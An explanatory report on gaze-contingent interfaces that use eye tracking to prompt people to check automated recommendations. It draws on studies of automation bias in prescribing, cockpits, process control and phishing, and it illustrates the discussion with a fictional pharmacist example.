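# Gaze-contingent interfaces that prompt users to verify automated recommendations

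## Automated recommendations, verification and eye tracking

A gaze-contingent verification interface is a computer display that uses an eye tracker to estimate whether a person has looked at the data behind an automated recommendation. If the person has not, the interface may withhold the Accept button, mark the neglected data, or issue a reminder. The aim is to stop people from following a machine's wrong advice when they have the information to catch the error. Most research on this problem comes from aviation and process control, where operators have supervised automated systems for decades. Researchers in medicine and software development have taken it up more recently.

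In a fictional example, a hospital pharmacist's screen recommends a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood. The patient's kidneys are failing, so at that dose the drug would build up to a harmful level. The laboratory values that show the problem are a few centimetres away on the same screen, but the pharmacist finds the dose familiar and clicks Accept without looking at them.

The kidney values are the *source data*, the information from which a user could judge the recommendation independently. In other settings, the source data may be raw readings, images or cited documents. *Verification* means comparing a recommendation with the source data before accepting or rejecting it. The pharmacist skipped that step and made a *commission error*, which is acting on a wrong recommendation. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out. The pharmacist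 would have made one by letting a doctor's harmful order through because a system that normally warned of dangerous doses gave no warning.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information, and it can produce errors of either kind. *Complacency*, a related term, means lax monitoring of a system that usually works. For example, a pharmacist who has seen several hundred correct doses might answer the telephone while accepting the next one.

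### Why people accept without checking

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, and treated automation bias as a special case of biased decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. On their account, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions do not prevent it. If they are right, telling the pharmacist at the start of a shift to check kidney function will do little, and a designer has some reason to try a remedy that acts on attention when the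 decision is made.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one clearly unsafe drug order. Depending on the scenario, the system gave a correct alert about that order, gave no alerts, or missed the unsafe order and gave a false alert about a safe one. The students missed the unsafe order in 49% of scenarios without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% with false alerts. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7% without alerts.

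The experimenters had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the system included a standard drug reference for doing so. Students differ from practising pharmacists, and an alert about an order differs slightly from a recommended dose, but the check is much the same. The 49% also matters for any remedy aimed at automation bias, because those students missed about half of the unsafe orders without automated advice.

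People treat newer AI systems in a similar way. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

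The programmers took at least one step beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks. Often the step was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In nine of the 43 failures, they had produced evidence that exposed the defect, but they misread it in five cases and recognised the defect without managing to repair it in the other four. The programmers had a harder job than the pharmacist, because they had to work out a revealing test or find the fault in the code, whereas the pharmacist needs only to look at a number and know what it implies.

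Users sometimes have reasons to skip a check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may default to a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. Some said they deliberately checked less because the work mattered little or because the system had been right many times. Others realized they had been checking less only after something went wrong. This second group might welcome a timely reminder more than people who had decided the check was not worth making.

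### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker estimates where on a display a person's eyes are pointing and outputs a stream of gaze samples, each with a time and a screen position. Software sorts the samples into *fixations*, short periods in which the eye rests on one place, and *saccades*, the quick jumps between them. *Analysis of the thinking process of pharmacists in response to changes*, a study of dispensing, used this procedure under tightly controlled conditions. A pharmacist sat two metres from a large screen with forehead and chin held still, and the researchers derived fixations and saccades from pixel coordinates.

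To connect gaze with content, a designer divides the screen into *areas of interest*, regions that the system treats as single items when it records gaze. The pharmacist's screen might have one around the recommended dose and another around the kidney values. *Dwell time* is the total time the user spends looking at an area. The system also records the order of events, so software can determine whether the pharmacist looked at the kidney values before or after the recommendation appeared.

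Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used these measures on 30 working pharmacists, with webcams instead of laboratory equipment. Each pharmacist decided 200 times whether a photograph of a filled medicine bottle matched a reference image of the correct drug. In half of the trials, an AI system also displayed its verdict. A typical fixation lasted about 0.22 seconds. Without AI help, the median dwell time was 0.80 seconds on the photograph of the pills and 0.44 seconds on the reference image. A professional can therefore make this kind of check with little more than a second of looking, which gives an interface little gaze data to work with. Checking a dose against kidney function takes more reasoning than matching pictures of pills, but it may not take more looking.

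In that trial, the median dwell time on the photograph was 1.30 seconds when the AI's advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. Tsai and colleagues interpret the difference as extra mental processing, which is plausible, but the tracker measured only how long the eyes stayed. The researchers removed extreme dwell times to eliminate calibration failures and measurement error, which left 5,205 of the 6,000 trials. An interface can't clean its data afterward in this way, because it has to act on whatever reading it has when the pharmacist clicks.

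The tracker records only where the pharmacist looked and when. It can register that the pharmacist's gaze rested on the kidney values for 0.4 seconds before the click, but not whether the pharmacist noticed the number, knew what it meant for the dose, or had read it on a paper chart ten minutes earlier. People do sometimes look at a thing without noticing it. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded gaze and found no reliable sign in it of who would repair a hidden defect. Across all participants, successful tasks had fewer fixations per minute than unsuccessful ones (147 against 167), but among the 16 people who repaired one defect and missed another, successful tasks had more. The result is discouraging for general gaze measures. However, these figures describe eye movement over a whole task, so they are only weak evidence about an interface for the pharmacist, which would rely on whether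 the eyes reached one particular panel.

### The loop and the argument for it

The interface works as a loop with three steps. The first is an *inspection criterion*, the rule for what the user must look at, when and how much. For the pharmacist, the rule might require that gaze has rested on the kidney values for some minimum time since the recommendation appeared. The second step is the *trigger*, the event that sets off the interface's response if the user has not met the criterion. This could be a click on Accept. The third step is the response, after which the software keeps recording gaze and applies the criterion again.

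Designers have three main responses to choose from, and can combine them:

- **Delay.** The interface holds back acceptance. In the strictest version, a *gaze gate*, the Accept button stays inactive until the pharmacist has met the inspection criterion.
- **Highlight.** The interface draws a border around the kidney values or brightens them, and the pharmacist remains free to accept.
- **Prompt.** A written or spoken message asks the pharmacist to check kidney function before accepting.

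A hospital could do something similar without an eye tracker, for instance by making every pharmacist enter the kidney value before accepting any dose. Such a step is a *cognitive forcing function*, which makes users think before they accept advice, regardless of where they have looked. The purpose of adding an eye tracker is to interrupt only the pharmacists who have not looked at the kidney values.

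The case for the design rests on five premises:

1. Many errors occur because the user did not inspect the source data.
2. Gaze shows when this happens.
3. The response brings inspection about.
4. Inspection obtained in this way improves the decision.
5. The gain exceeds the cost and lasts once users adapt.

The losses under premises 1 to 4 compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of wrong acceptances involve uninspected source data, that the tracker catches 80% of those, that the interface's response gets the user to look at the data in 80% of the cases caught, and that half of those looks improve the decision. The interface would prevent 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 19%, of wrong acceptances, which is much less than any of the four figures alone would suggest. That might still be well worth having in a hospital.

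Research on prescribing directly supports Premise 1. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, compared prescribing with and without automated decision support. They found that the support reduced verification and that, when it was wrong, less verification was associated with more errors. This association does not establish that making people check would remove the errors, because people who check less may also differ in knowledge or care.

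The pharmacists' pill-matching study suggests that looking at the evidence may not be enough to catch an AI's mistake. Tsai and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 fixations per trial on the photograph of the pills without AI help, and 4.3 when the AI gave a verdict with no indication of its uncertainty. Wrong advice from that version of the AI still lowered the pharmacists' accuracy. Some of them may have looked at the pills much as usual and accepted the wrong ones anyway. However, the averages cover all trials, so they don't show whether pharmacists looked less in the trials where they erred.

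Premise 4 depends on more than where the user looks. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework for human oversight in which successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. The fictional pharmacist is in a good position on all three because the decisive values are on the screen, a trained pharmacist can interpret them, and rejecting the dose takes one click. A user who has to judge a summary of forty cited documents is in a much worse position, and highlighting the citations would help that user less.

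As for premise 5, the burden of interruptions depends heavily on how often the automation is wrong, and error rates tend to be higher in experiments than in practice. The pill-recognition model in the trial by Tsai and colleagues was 98.46% accurate, but the researchers added errors that lowered its accuracy to 79% so that they would have enough mistakes to study. If a dosing system were right 98 times in 100, nearly every interruption would concern a correct recommendation, and a pharmacist could reasonably come to resent them or learn to get past them quickly.

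Most experiments relevant to these premises studied people doing related tasks, such as answering permission dialogs, monitoring cockpit instruments or supervising a partly automated car, rather than deciding whether to accept an AI recommendation.

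## Deciding from gaze that inspection was insufficient

Most working examples of inspection criteria come from cockpits and control rooms, and they fall into four types. A rule can set a minimum dwell time for an area of interest, set a deadline for looking at something that has changed, compare the user's scanning with that of experts, or compare the value the user last saw with the current value. These rules require different information from the designer and fail in different ways.

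### Dwell times, time limits and expert scans

Minimum dwell time is the simplest criterion. The designer needs only the boundary of the kidney panel and a minimum time, but the time is hard to choose. Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists matching pills without AI help looked at the reference image for a median of 0.44 seconds. A half-second minimum would have failed at least half of those trials, presumably including many in which the pharmacist had compared the pictures properly. A minimum of 0.2 seconds would pass almost anyone whose eyes stopped on the panel while moving elsewhere.

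Looking longer doesn't reliably mean inspecting better, either. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tracked the gaze of 25 military students who commanded a simulated convoy mission. Longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas were associated with worse performance. People may stare at a number because it puzzles them, and a minimum-dwell rule would count that time towards adequate inspection.

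The display built by Jei and colleagues used a time limit instead. The software detected critical changes, such as the destruction of a drone or the convoy's entry into the range of enemy weapons. After each change, the commander had three seconds to look at the relevant area. If the commander had not looked by then, the display added a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box. If the commander was already looking there, the display added no alert.

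With a time limit, the designer does not have to decide how long a look should last, but must list every change that matters, and the software must detect each one as it happens. A commander who happens to be looking at the right place satisfies the rule even without noticing the change. The pharmacist's screen has a more basic problem, because the kidney values were there from the start and no change starts the timer. The timer could start when the recommendation appears, but a pharmacist who reads the rest of the record carefully might take well over three seconds to reach the kidney panel.

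Thresholds can be based on how experts scan. Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2018), in *Intelligent cockpit*, recorded 12 airline pilots in a flight simulator as they flew three kinds of manual landing, twice each. In two of the three, the pilots also had to call out their distance from a radio beacon. The researchers divided the cockpit into areas of interest and measured how long each one went without a fixation. They planned to use these gaps to set tolerances for the Flight Eye-Tracking Assistant (FETA), which would sound an alarm when a pilot left an instrument unwatched for longer than the tolerance. If two alarms competed, priority would depend on the frequency of fixations. The reference data would differ between phases of flight.

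An expert-scan rule requires new recordings of experts for every screen layout and task. A hospital might need separate recordings for different types of drug, since experts have no reason to look at kidney values when the kidneys do not clear the drug. *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, a 2021 preprint by Schwerd and Schulte, adds two objections to gaze statistics. A pilot who scans well for most of a flight can have good averages despite missing one thing in a few critical seconds. Normal scanning is also a poor standard when the situation is abnormal. FETA had a related problem. After it gave false alarms, its developers concluded that it should take the state of the aircraft into account.

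### The gap between what the user saw and what is now true

Schwerd and Schulte designed their own rule to combine gaze with the state of the aircraft. For each quantity, the software keeps two values: the one on display when the pilot last fixated the indicator, and the current one. It assumes that the pilot took in the first value and has learned of no change since. The difference between the two is d, and the software converts it into a score called the *awareness deviation*:

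f = 1 − exp(−|d|/c)

For each quantity, the designer sets the constant c to the size of difference that matters for the task. The score is 0 when the pilot's last-seen value is still correct and approaches 1 as the gap between that value and the current one grows. With c at 30 knots, a gap of 10 knots gives 0.28, 30 gives 0.63 and 100 gives 0.96. Schwerd and Schulte chose this curve so that the score would stop growing in proportion to the gap once the gap was large.

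An alert follows when f stays above 0.6 for a set delay. The value of f exceeds 0.6 when exp(−|d|/c) is below 0.4, so |d| must exceed c × ln 2.5, or about 0.92c. The constants and delays below come from Schwerd and Schulte, and the third column is calculated from the formula.

| Quantity | Constant c | Gap at which f passes 0.6 | Delay before alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 200 ft | about 183 ft | 2 s |
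| Speed | 30 knots | about 27 knots | 2 s |
| Route | 3,000 m | about 2,750 m | 3 s |
| Aircraft warning | 1 | any unseen change | 5 s |
| New message | 1 | any unseen change | 5 s |

For warnings and messages, d can only be 0 or 1. An unseen warning scores 0.63, barely over the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.65 to reduce altitude alerts would also switch off every alert about an unseen warning, unless c changed too.

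The exponential does not affect when an alert goes off. Because f always rises with |d|, the software could just check whether the gap exceeds 0.92c. The curve is useful because it puts feet, knots and warning lights on one scale and keeps a single huge gap from dominating an average. Schwerd and Schulte used averages to validate the score. Among ten pilots flying without alerts, mean awareness deviation correlated with tracking error at 0.88 for altitude and 0.75 for speed.

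Their published pseudocode is a loop that runs for each quantity. Suppose a pilot reads a speed of 300 knots and looks away just before a gust hits the aircraft:

1. At 0 seconds, the last-seen value and the current value are both 300 knots, so f is 0. The software has no start time in memory.
2. At 1 second, the speed is 320 knots. The gap of 20 knots gives an f of 0.49, which is below the threshold, so nothing changes.
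3. At 2 seconds, the speed is 340 knots. The gap of 40 knots gives an f of 0.74, and the software stores this moment as the start time.
4. At 3 seconds, the speed is still 340 knots, but only one second has passed since the start time. There is no alert.
5. Just after 4 seconds, the two-second delay has run out. A computer-generated voice calls out "SPEED", and the software clears the start time.
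6. The pilot looks at the speed indicator. The last-seen value becomes 340 knots and f drops to 0.

A glance at the indicator at 3 seconds would have reset f and prevented the alert. If the pilot ignored the voice, the next pass of the loop would store a new start time, and a second alert would follow about two seconds later. The pseudocode uses two names for what is evidently one variable, the stored start time. The paper also gives the speed delay as two seconds in its list of constants but three in its description of a recorded alert.

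This rule suits displays whose values change. A single fixation brings the pilot up to date, so the designer does not have to set a minimum dwell time, and the need for another look depends on how far the value has moved. If the altitude holds steady for five minutes, the pilot can ignore it for that long without an alert, whereas an expert-scan rule might trigger one. If the speed rises from 300 to 340 knots and returns to 300 before the pilot looks, f returns to 0 because the pilot's last reading is correct again.

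However, the awareness deviation measures outdated knowledge, and a pilot with outdated knowledge may be making no error. Schwerd and Schulte found route alerts where pilots had made no error, probably for this reason. For positions, they define d as the distance between two points. If those points are the aircraft's last-seen and current positions, a jet flying at 300 knots covers the critical 2,750 metres in about 18 seconds. A pilot who did not look at the map for 21 seconds would then get an alert even when exactly on course. Schwerd and Schulte recommend longer delays for changes that pilots can predict.

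The opposite failure can occur with speed. The experiment counted a speed as wrong once it was more than 15 knots from the target, but the gap has to reach about 27 knots before the delay begins. A pilot who last saw the correct speed could drift 20 knots away from it without hearing an alert.

### A rule for a screen that does not change

The awareness deviation is of little use on the pharmacist's screen. Before the first fixation on the kidney values, there is no last-seen value to compare, and afterward the deviation stays at 0 because the values do not change. It is more useful to check which values the pharmacist viewed before clicking Accept. The adaptation that follows is this report's own illustration. Schwerd and Schulte did not propose it, and no experiment has tested it.

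Suppose the right dose depends on kidney function, body weight and the date of the blood test. For each item, the software stores the version that the pharmacist last fixated, or none if the pharmacist has not fixated the item yet. It sets d to 0 if the stored version is current and to 1 otherwise, as Schwerd and Schulte do for messages. When the pharmacist clicks Accept, the click takes effect only if no item has a d of 1. If the pharmacist has seen the kidney function and the weight but not the date, the software can point to the date alone. The rule needs no delay, because the click determines when the software judges whether inspection was sufficient.

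The formula becomes useful again if the laboratory sends a new result while the record is open. For kidney function, expressed as a filtration rate in millilitres per minute, a designer might set c at 15. A drop from 32 to 30 would then give an f of 0.12, too small to require a second look, but a drop from 60 to 30 would give 0.86, and the pharmacist would have to look again before accepting.

The designer must also decide when to start counting fixations. A rule that counts only those made after the recommendation appears would fail a pharmacist who reads the kidney values first, works out a dose and then compares it with the recommendation. That is a thorough way to verify, and an interface should not discourage it. Counting from when the patient's record opens would avoid this problem but would also pass a pharmacist who saw the values early and never related them to the dose.

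Someone must also specify which data matter for which decision. *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* treats this as the central question in moving the awareness model from the laboratory to military aircraft, and describes a task analysis with eight fighter pilots to answer it. Pharmacists could do the same for common drugs, since dosing references already list the measurements that matter. This would be much harder to do for an AI system that answers open questions from forty cited documents, because nobody can say in advance which passage is decisive.

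### Choosing how strict to be

A *false trigger* occurs when the interface responds to a user who had already checked or did not need to. A *missed trigger* occurs when it does not respond to a user who had not checked. A stricter criterion for sufficient inspection reduces missed triggers but increases false ones.

A stricter criterion for sufficient inspection can be a poor trade when most people check properly. Suppose pharmacists verify 900 of 1,000 recommendations and skip 100 (all figures here are invented). A lenient criterion catches 60 of the 100 skipped checks and wrongly interrupts 18 of the 900 proper ones, so 77% of its interruptions are justified. A strict criterion catches 90 but wrongly interrupts 180, so only a third are justified. It catches 30 more skipped checks but adds 162 false interruptions. A hospital might accept that for a drug that is lethal at the wrong dose,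 but not for a mild laxative.

A designer using the awareness deviation can adjust the constant, the threshold and the delay. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would cut the critical altitude gap from 183 to 102 feet, and raising it to 0.8 would increase the gap to 322 feet. The delay avoids alerting pilots who are about to look anyway. Without alerts, Schwerd and Schulte's pilots took an average of 0.93 seconds to look at the altitude after a disturbance, so most of them would look before a two-second delay ended.

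How a system defines a fixation also affects the balance. *Enhancing Pilot Situational Awareness with Eye Tracking* (2026) describes a cockpit system that marks overlooked objects. The paper links the system's false positives to how it decides whether a fixation counts. The developers plan to refine the fixation thresholds and to model peripheral vision, since a pilot may notice something without looking straight at it.

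### When the tracker is slightly wrong

All of these rules assume that the tracker locates the gaze accurately. In Schwerd and Schulte's study, the mean error after calibration was 1.04 degrees. For someone sitting 70 centimetres from a screen, that is 70 × tan(1.04°), or about 1.3 centimetres. The rows of a laboratory table may be only 0.6 centimetres apart. A pharmacist could read the kidney value while the tracker placed the gaze two rows down, on potassium, which would cause a false trigger. The reverse error would cause a missed trigger.

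Schwerd and Schulte avoided most of this problem by placing their areas of interest far apart, but they warn that the indicators in a real cockpit are much closer together. A designer can enlarge the rows or treat the whole laboratory panel as one area. Treating the panel as one area makes the trigger more reliable but less specific, since it can detect that the pharmacist looked at the results but not which result they looked at.

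Cheaper equipment makes the problem worse. *Can Webcam Gaze Constrain Mesa-Objectives in Driving Models?* (2026) cites mean errors of 130 to 257 pixels for a browser-based tracker. On a 24-inch monitor 1,920 pixels wide, that is roughly 3.6 to 7.1 centimetres, enough to confuse one panel with the next. The paper also notes that such errors are spatially correlated rather than random. A longer look may therefore not average them out, and the tracker could keep placing the pharmacist's gaze on the same wrong panel.

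Sometimes an interface has no usable gaze data. Jei and colleagues had to exclude two participants' results from the condition with gaze-based cues because they could not calibrate the eye tracker properly. An interface therefore needs a separate rule for missing data, so that it does not treat people whose eyes it cannot track well as people who never look.

### Criteria learned from data

Several recent systems replace the hand-written rule with a model that learns from examples. A model's value depends on what its developers trained it to predict, and so far developers have not trained these models to predict verification.

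*Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) studied 26 postgraduate students who watched for warnings in a simplified air traffic control task. It sorted the outcomes into four types: the student never fixated the warning, fixated it without registering it, registered it but misjudged it, or detected it correctly. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified the outcomes with up to 80% precision. This goes further than the hand-written rules, which cannot distinguish looking from noticing. But the researchers defined the first type by the absence of a fixation, so the model was partly relearning their definition from gaze data. An interface for the pharmacist would depend on telling apart the other three types, in which the person did look.

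*Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead based its labels on people's actions and answers. Thirty people performed chest compressions on a mannequin while an augmented-reality headset guided them, and at some point the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. The researchers rated each person's awareness as good or poor from what they did and how they answered questions afterward. A neural network then predicted the rating from seven seconds of gaze recorded before the incident. It was right 83.0% of the time for people who were not in its training data. Awareness was good in 36 of the 60 trials, so always predicting "good" would have been right about 60% of the time. The network did better than that, but on few trials, and the researchers did not test whether a warning based on its prediction would help.

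The study closest to the use of AI output did not use an eye tracker. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people to write an announcement or advertisement with a chatbot and then tested them on facts in their own final drafts. The 1,187 answers served as labels for a model that used mouse and keyboard activity to predict whether a person would recognise a fact correctly. Given one fact that a person had recognised correctly and one that the person had not, the model ranked them in the right order about 81% of the time.

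Time on screen alone was a weak guide to what people would recognise. Mei and colleagues estimated that people recognised 67.0% of the facts they had handled little after short exposure, and 75.3% after long exposure. With long exposure and more active handling, such as revisiting and revising, the figure was 81.8%. Recognising what a text says is less demanding than checking whether it is true, but the result suggests that an interface relying on dwell time alone would ignore useful evidence already available from the mouse and keyboard.

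In radiology, learned models have begun to serve the same purpose as an expert-scan database. *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (2024) presents CoRaX, which runs after the radiologist has finished a reading. It combines the X-ray image, the report and the radiologist's gaze, and refers possible misses back for another look. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) presents GazeX, which learned from the inspection patterns of many radiologists. In case studies, GazeX marked findings that some radiologists had left out. These cases are evidence that it can find abnormalities, but not that it can judge whether a particular radiologist has inspected an image well enough.

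Language models can also interpret gaze directly. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) fitted readers with smart glasses and sent a language model a picture every half-second with the point of gaze marked. The model listed what the reader had looked at, and a second step used the list to infer where the reader had struggled. An assistant then discussed the text with the reader. Among 36 participants, recall was 96.3% with this assistant and 88.9% with one that had only the text. Readers also rated the gaze-based analysis as more accurate (5.50 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale). Scores on tests of definitions and deeper understanding did not differ significantly.

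Danry and colleagues found better recall and a favourable opinion of the analysis, but did not test checking. Several readers complained that the model classified rereading for confirmation, or comparing two terms, as confusion. This is a problem for a verification interface, because a pharmacist who looks back and forth between a dose and a kidney value is doing what the interface should encourage. The analysis also ran only after people finished reading, because real-time interruptions in early pilot sessions often came at bad moments. *GazeCopilot* (2025) feeds live gaze measurements into a language model's prompts and improved people's comprehension of code, but that experiment did not test checking either.

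A learned criterion can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), 30 people made 1,800 choices between pairs of images. A model using all the gaze measurements predicted the choice with 75.1% accuracy, and a model using only the location of the last fixation reached 76%. People's eyes tended to finish on the image they were about to pick. A model that predicted the pharmacist's clicks this way could be right most of the time but contain almost no information about whether the pharmacist had examined the kidney values. To avoid this, developers would need recordings with a record, independent of gaze, of whether each person had compared the recommendation with the source data, which none of these studies collected.

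## Looking at evidence and checking it

To verify the recommended dose, the pharmacist has to look at the kidney values, notice that the filtration rate is 25, understand that a patient with that rate clears this drug slowly, and compare the recommended dose with one that would suit such a patient. Failure at any of these steps can lead the pharmacist to click Accept. An eye tracker records only where the pharmacist looked, so a prompt triggered by gaze can respond only to a failure to look.

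Premise 1 is that many errors occur because users don't inspect the source data. Every case in which a user looks at the data and still accepts a wrong recommendation counts against it. Premise 2, that gaze shows when users haven't inspected the data, depends on how closely where people look matches what they are thinking about.

### The eye-mind assumption

Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter gave the classic statement of that link in 1980, in a theory of reading. Their *eye-mind assumption* is that the eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. They proposed it for people reading a text to understand it. Gaze interfaces extend it to numbers on a screen, and to people who may mainly want to finish the task.

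A gate that opens after half a second of gaze relies on the assumption that users process what they look at. Triggering a prompt when there was no gaze relies on the assumption that users haven't processed what they didn't look at. Mumaw and Billman, who study airline pilots, describe exceptions to both assumptions in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (2023).

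One exception is the expert who checks in a single glance. Some research that Mumaw and Billman cite suggests that short fixations may be a sign of expertise, because skilled pilots take in information more efficiently. A half-second rule would fail an experienced pharmacist who checks this quickly.

Conversely, a person can stare at the data while thinking about something else. Pilots sometimes look at their instruments while thinking about a holiday or a family problem. They may also keep their eyes on a display while working out a complicated radio instruction, much as a pharmacist might gaze at the kidney panel during a telephone call. A dwell-time rule would count all of this as inspection, along with any deliberate staring to satisfy the system. Pilots seem able to suppress mind-wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. Accepting a dose could be such a moment,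 although it may not feel like one after several hundred routine doses.

The reverse problem is that users can take in information through peripheral vision, without looking straight at it. Pilots can pick up a fast-changing airspeed this way, although they often then look at it directly. Peripheral vision should matter less on the pharmacist's screen than in a cockpit, because the kidney values displayed there do not move and small digits are hard to read away from the point of gaze. A red flag beside an abnormal result would be an exception, since the pharmacist could see it while looking at the next panel.

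Memory is probably the bigger difficulty in the pharmacist's case. A pharmacist who read the kidney values on an earlier screen can judge the dose without looking at them again. Counting earlier fixations would help only if that screen belonged to the same system. The software would also have no record of a conversation with the doctor.

### Wrong advice accepted after a full check

The most direct evidence on premise 1 comes from two experiments in process control. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named a cause. The students could check this diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and history graphs. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds. The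 students had trained for several hours, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it.

In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid. It gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to expose the error. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

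In the second experiment, 11 of 88 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. The simulation stopped immediately after the decision, and the experimenters asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. People answering permission dialogs have likewise noticed a danger and still accepted the request.

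Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported the second experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two publications describe the same 88 students. The 2010 paper also reports that in earlier studies with this task, up to half of the people who accepted wrong advice had looked up all the information that contradicted it.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances, or 55%, followed a full check of the readings. A trigger for missing inspection would not have activated in those cases. The earlier calculation of how many wrong acceptances an interface might prevent assumed that 60% involve uninspected data, which was an invented figure. Using the experiments' 45% instead, and leaving the other invented figures unchanged, lowers the result from about 19% to about 14%.

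The 55% may not apply to a hospital, because it rests on 29 errors by students who were told to check and usually did, opening more than 90% of the necessary readings on average. In a workplace where people check less, more of the errors would involve uninspected data, so a gaze trigger could catch more of them. The experimenters also logged clicks, not gaze. A click does not prove that the student then looked at the reading, but it is deliberate, whereas people can fixate on a number in passing. A rule based on fixations might therefore pass even more people who had not really checked.

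Manzey and colleagues describe most of the errors after a full check as looking but not seeing. The recall results fit that description, but a student might instead have seen the low nitrogen flow and then misremembered it after accepting a diagnosis that implied normal flow. Poor memory in general is a less likely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

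Timing data from the first experiment also support inattention as the explanation. Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted the mistake spent no longer than usual, as if nothing had surprised them.

This slowing is difficult to use as an inspection criterion. The pharmacists studied by Tsai and colleagues also looked longer at the pills when the AI was wrong, but a look of ordinary length can mean either that the advice was correct or that the user missed a contradiction. Software could distinguish these cases only if it already had information showing that the advice was wrong.

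Researchers have found a similar failure in a flight simulator, this time using an eye tracker. In an experiment that Mumaw and Billman describe, 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 in a mode that would prevent it from starting its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the indicator for the wrong mode and did nothing. They may not have noticed which mode it displayed, or they may have read it correctly without understanding what that mode would do. The gaze record would be the same either way. These pilots had no recommendation to accept or reject, so their task was closer to monitoring than to the pharmacist's decision.

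### Looking without knowing how to read the evidence

In *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, Xiong, Proctor and colleagues (2017) studied a task in which understanding was the main obstacle. A phishing page imitates a real login page to steal passwords. It can look identical to the real page, but its address must have a different domain, the part that identifies whose site it is. One fake page in the study had an address that began with Bank of America's name, but the actual domain came much later and belonged to someone else.

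In a laboratory experiment, 32 students rated the safety of six web pages using any information they liked, then rated six more after being told to focus on the address bar. Half of the pages in each set were fake. The instruction raised the share of viewing time spent on the address bar from about 7% to about 27%. The number of students who, on average, rated the fake pages as safe fell from 18 to 5, and the number who rated them as unsafe rose from 5 to 19.

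The improvement was substantial, but 13 of the 32 students still did not recognise the fake pages as unsafe while looking at the part of the screen that showed they were fake. The gain was smaller in an online experiment with 320 people, where the share who rated the fake pages as unsafe rose from 26% to 42%. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the laboratory students were more engaged. The instruction always came in the second half, so practice or growing suspicion may explain some of the gain in both experiments.

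Interviews with the students suggest why looking was not enough. Those who used the address bar mostly mentioned the green lock, the letters "https" or the length of the address. Everyone who mentioned length assumed that a longer address was less secure. Half of the students saw the domain in black and the rest of the address in grey, as popular browsers displayed it. Gaze maps suggested that this highlighting drew their eyes to the domain, but it did not significantly improve their judgements. Fifteen of those 16 students did not know what it was for.

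Before the instruction, most of the students rated the fake pages as safe, even though they fixated on the address bar of a fake page an average of 1.5 times when the domain was highlighted and 3.0 times when it was not. A lenient gaze rule that required only one fixation would therefore also have missed much of the problem, because it would often have counted the address bar as inspected.

A trained pharmacist knows how to read a filtration rate, so misunderstanding should be less common there than with web addresses. A trainee might still misunderstand the rate, as might a pharmacist checking a drug that is new to the pharmacy. Users of an AI system that cites technical papers are more like the students, since they may open the right passage and be unable to tell whether it supports the answer.

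### How well gaze predicts good decisions

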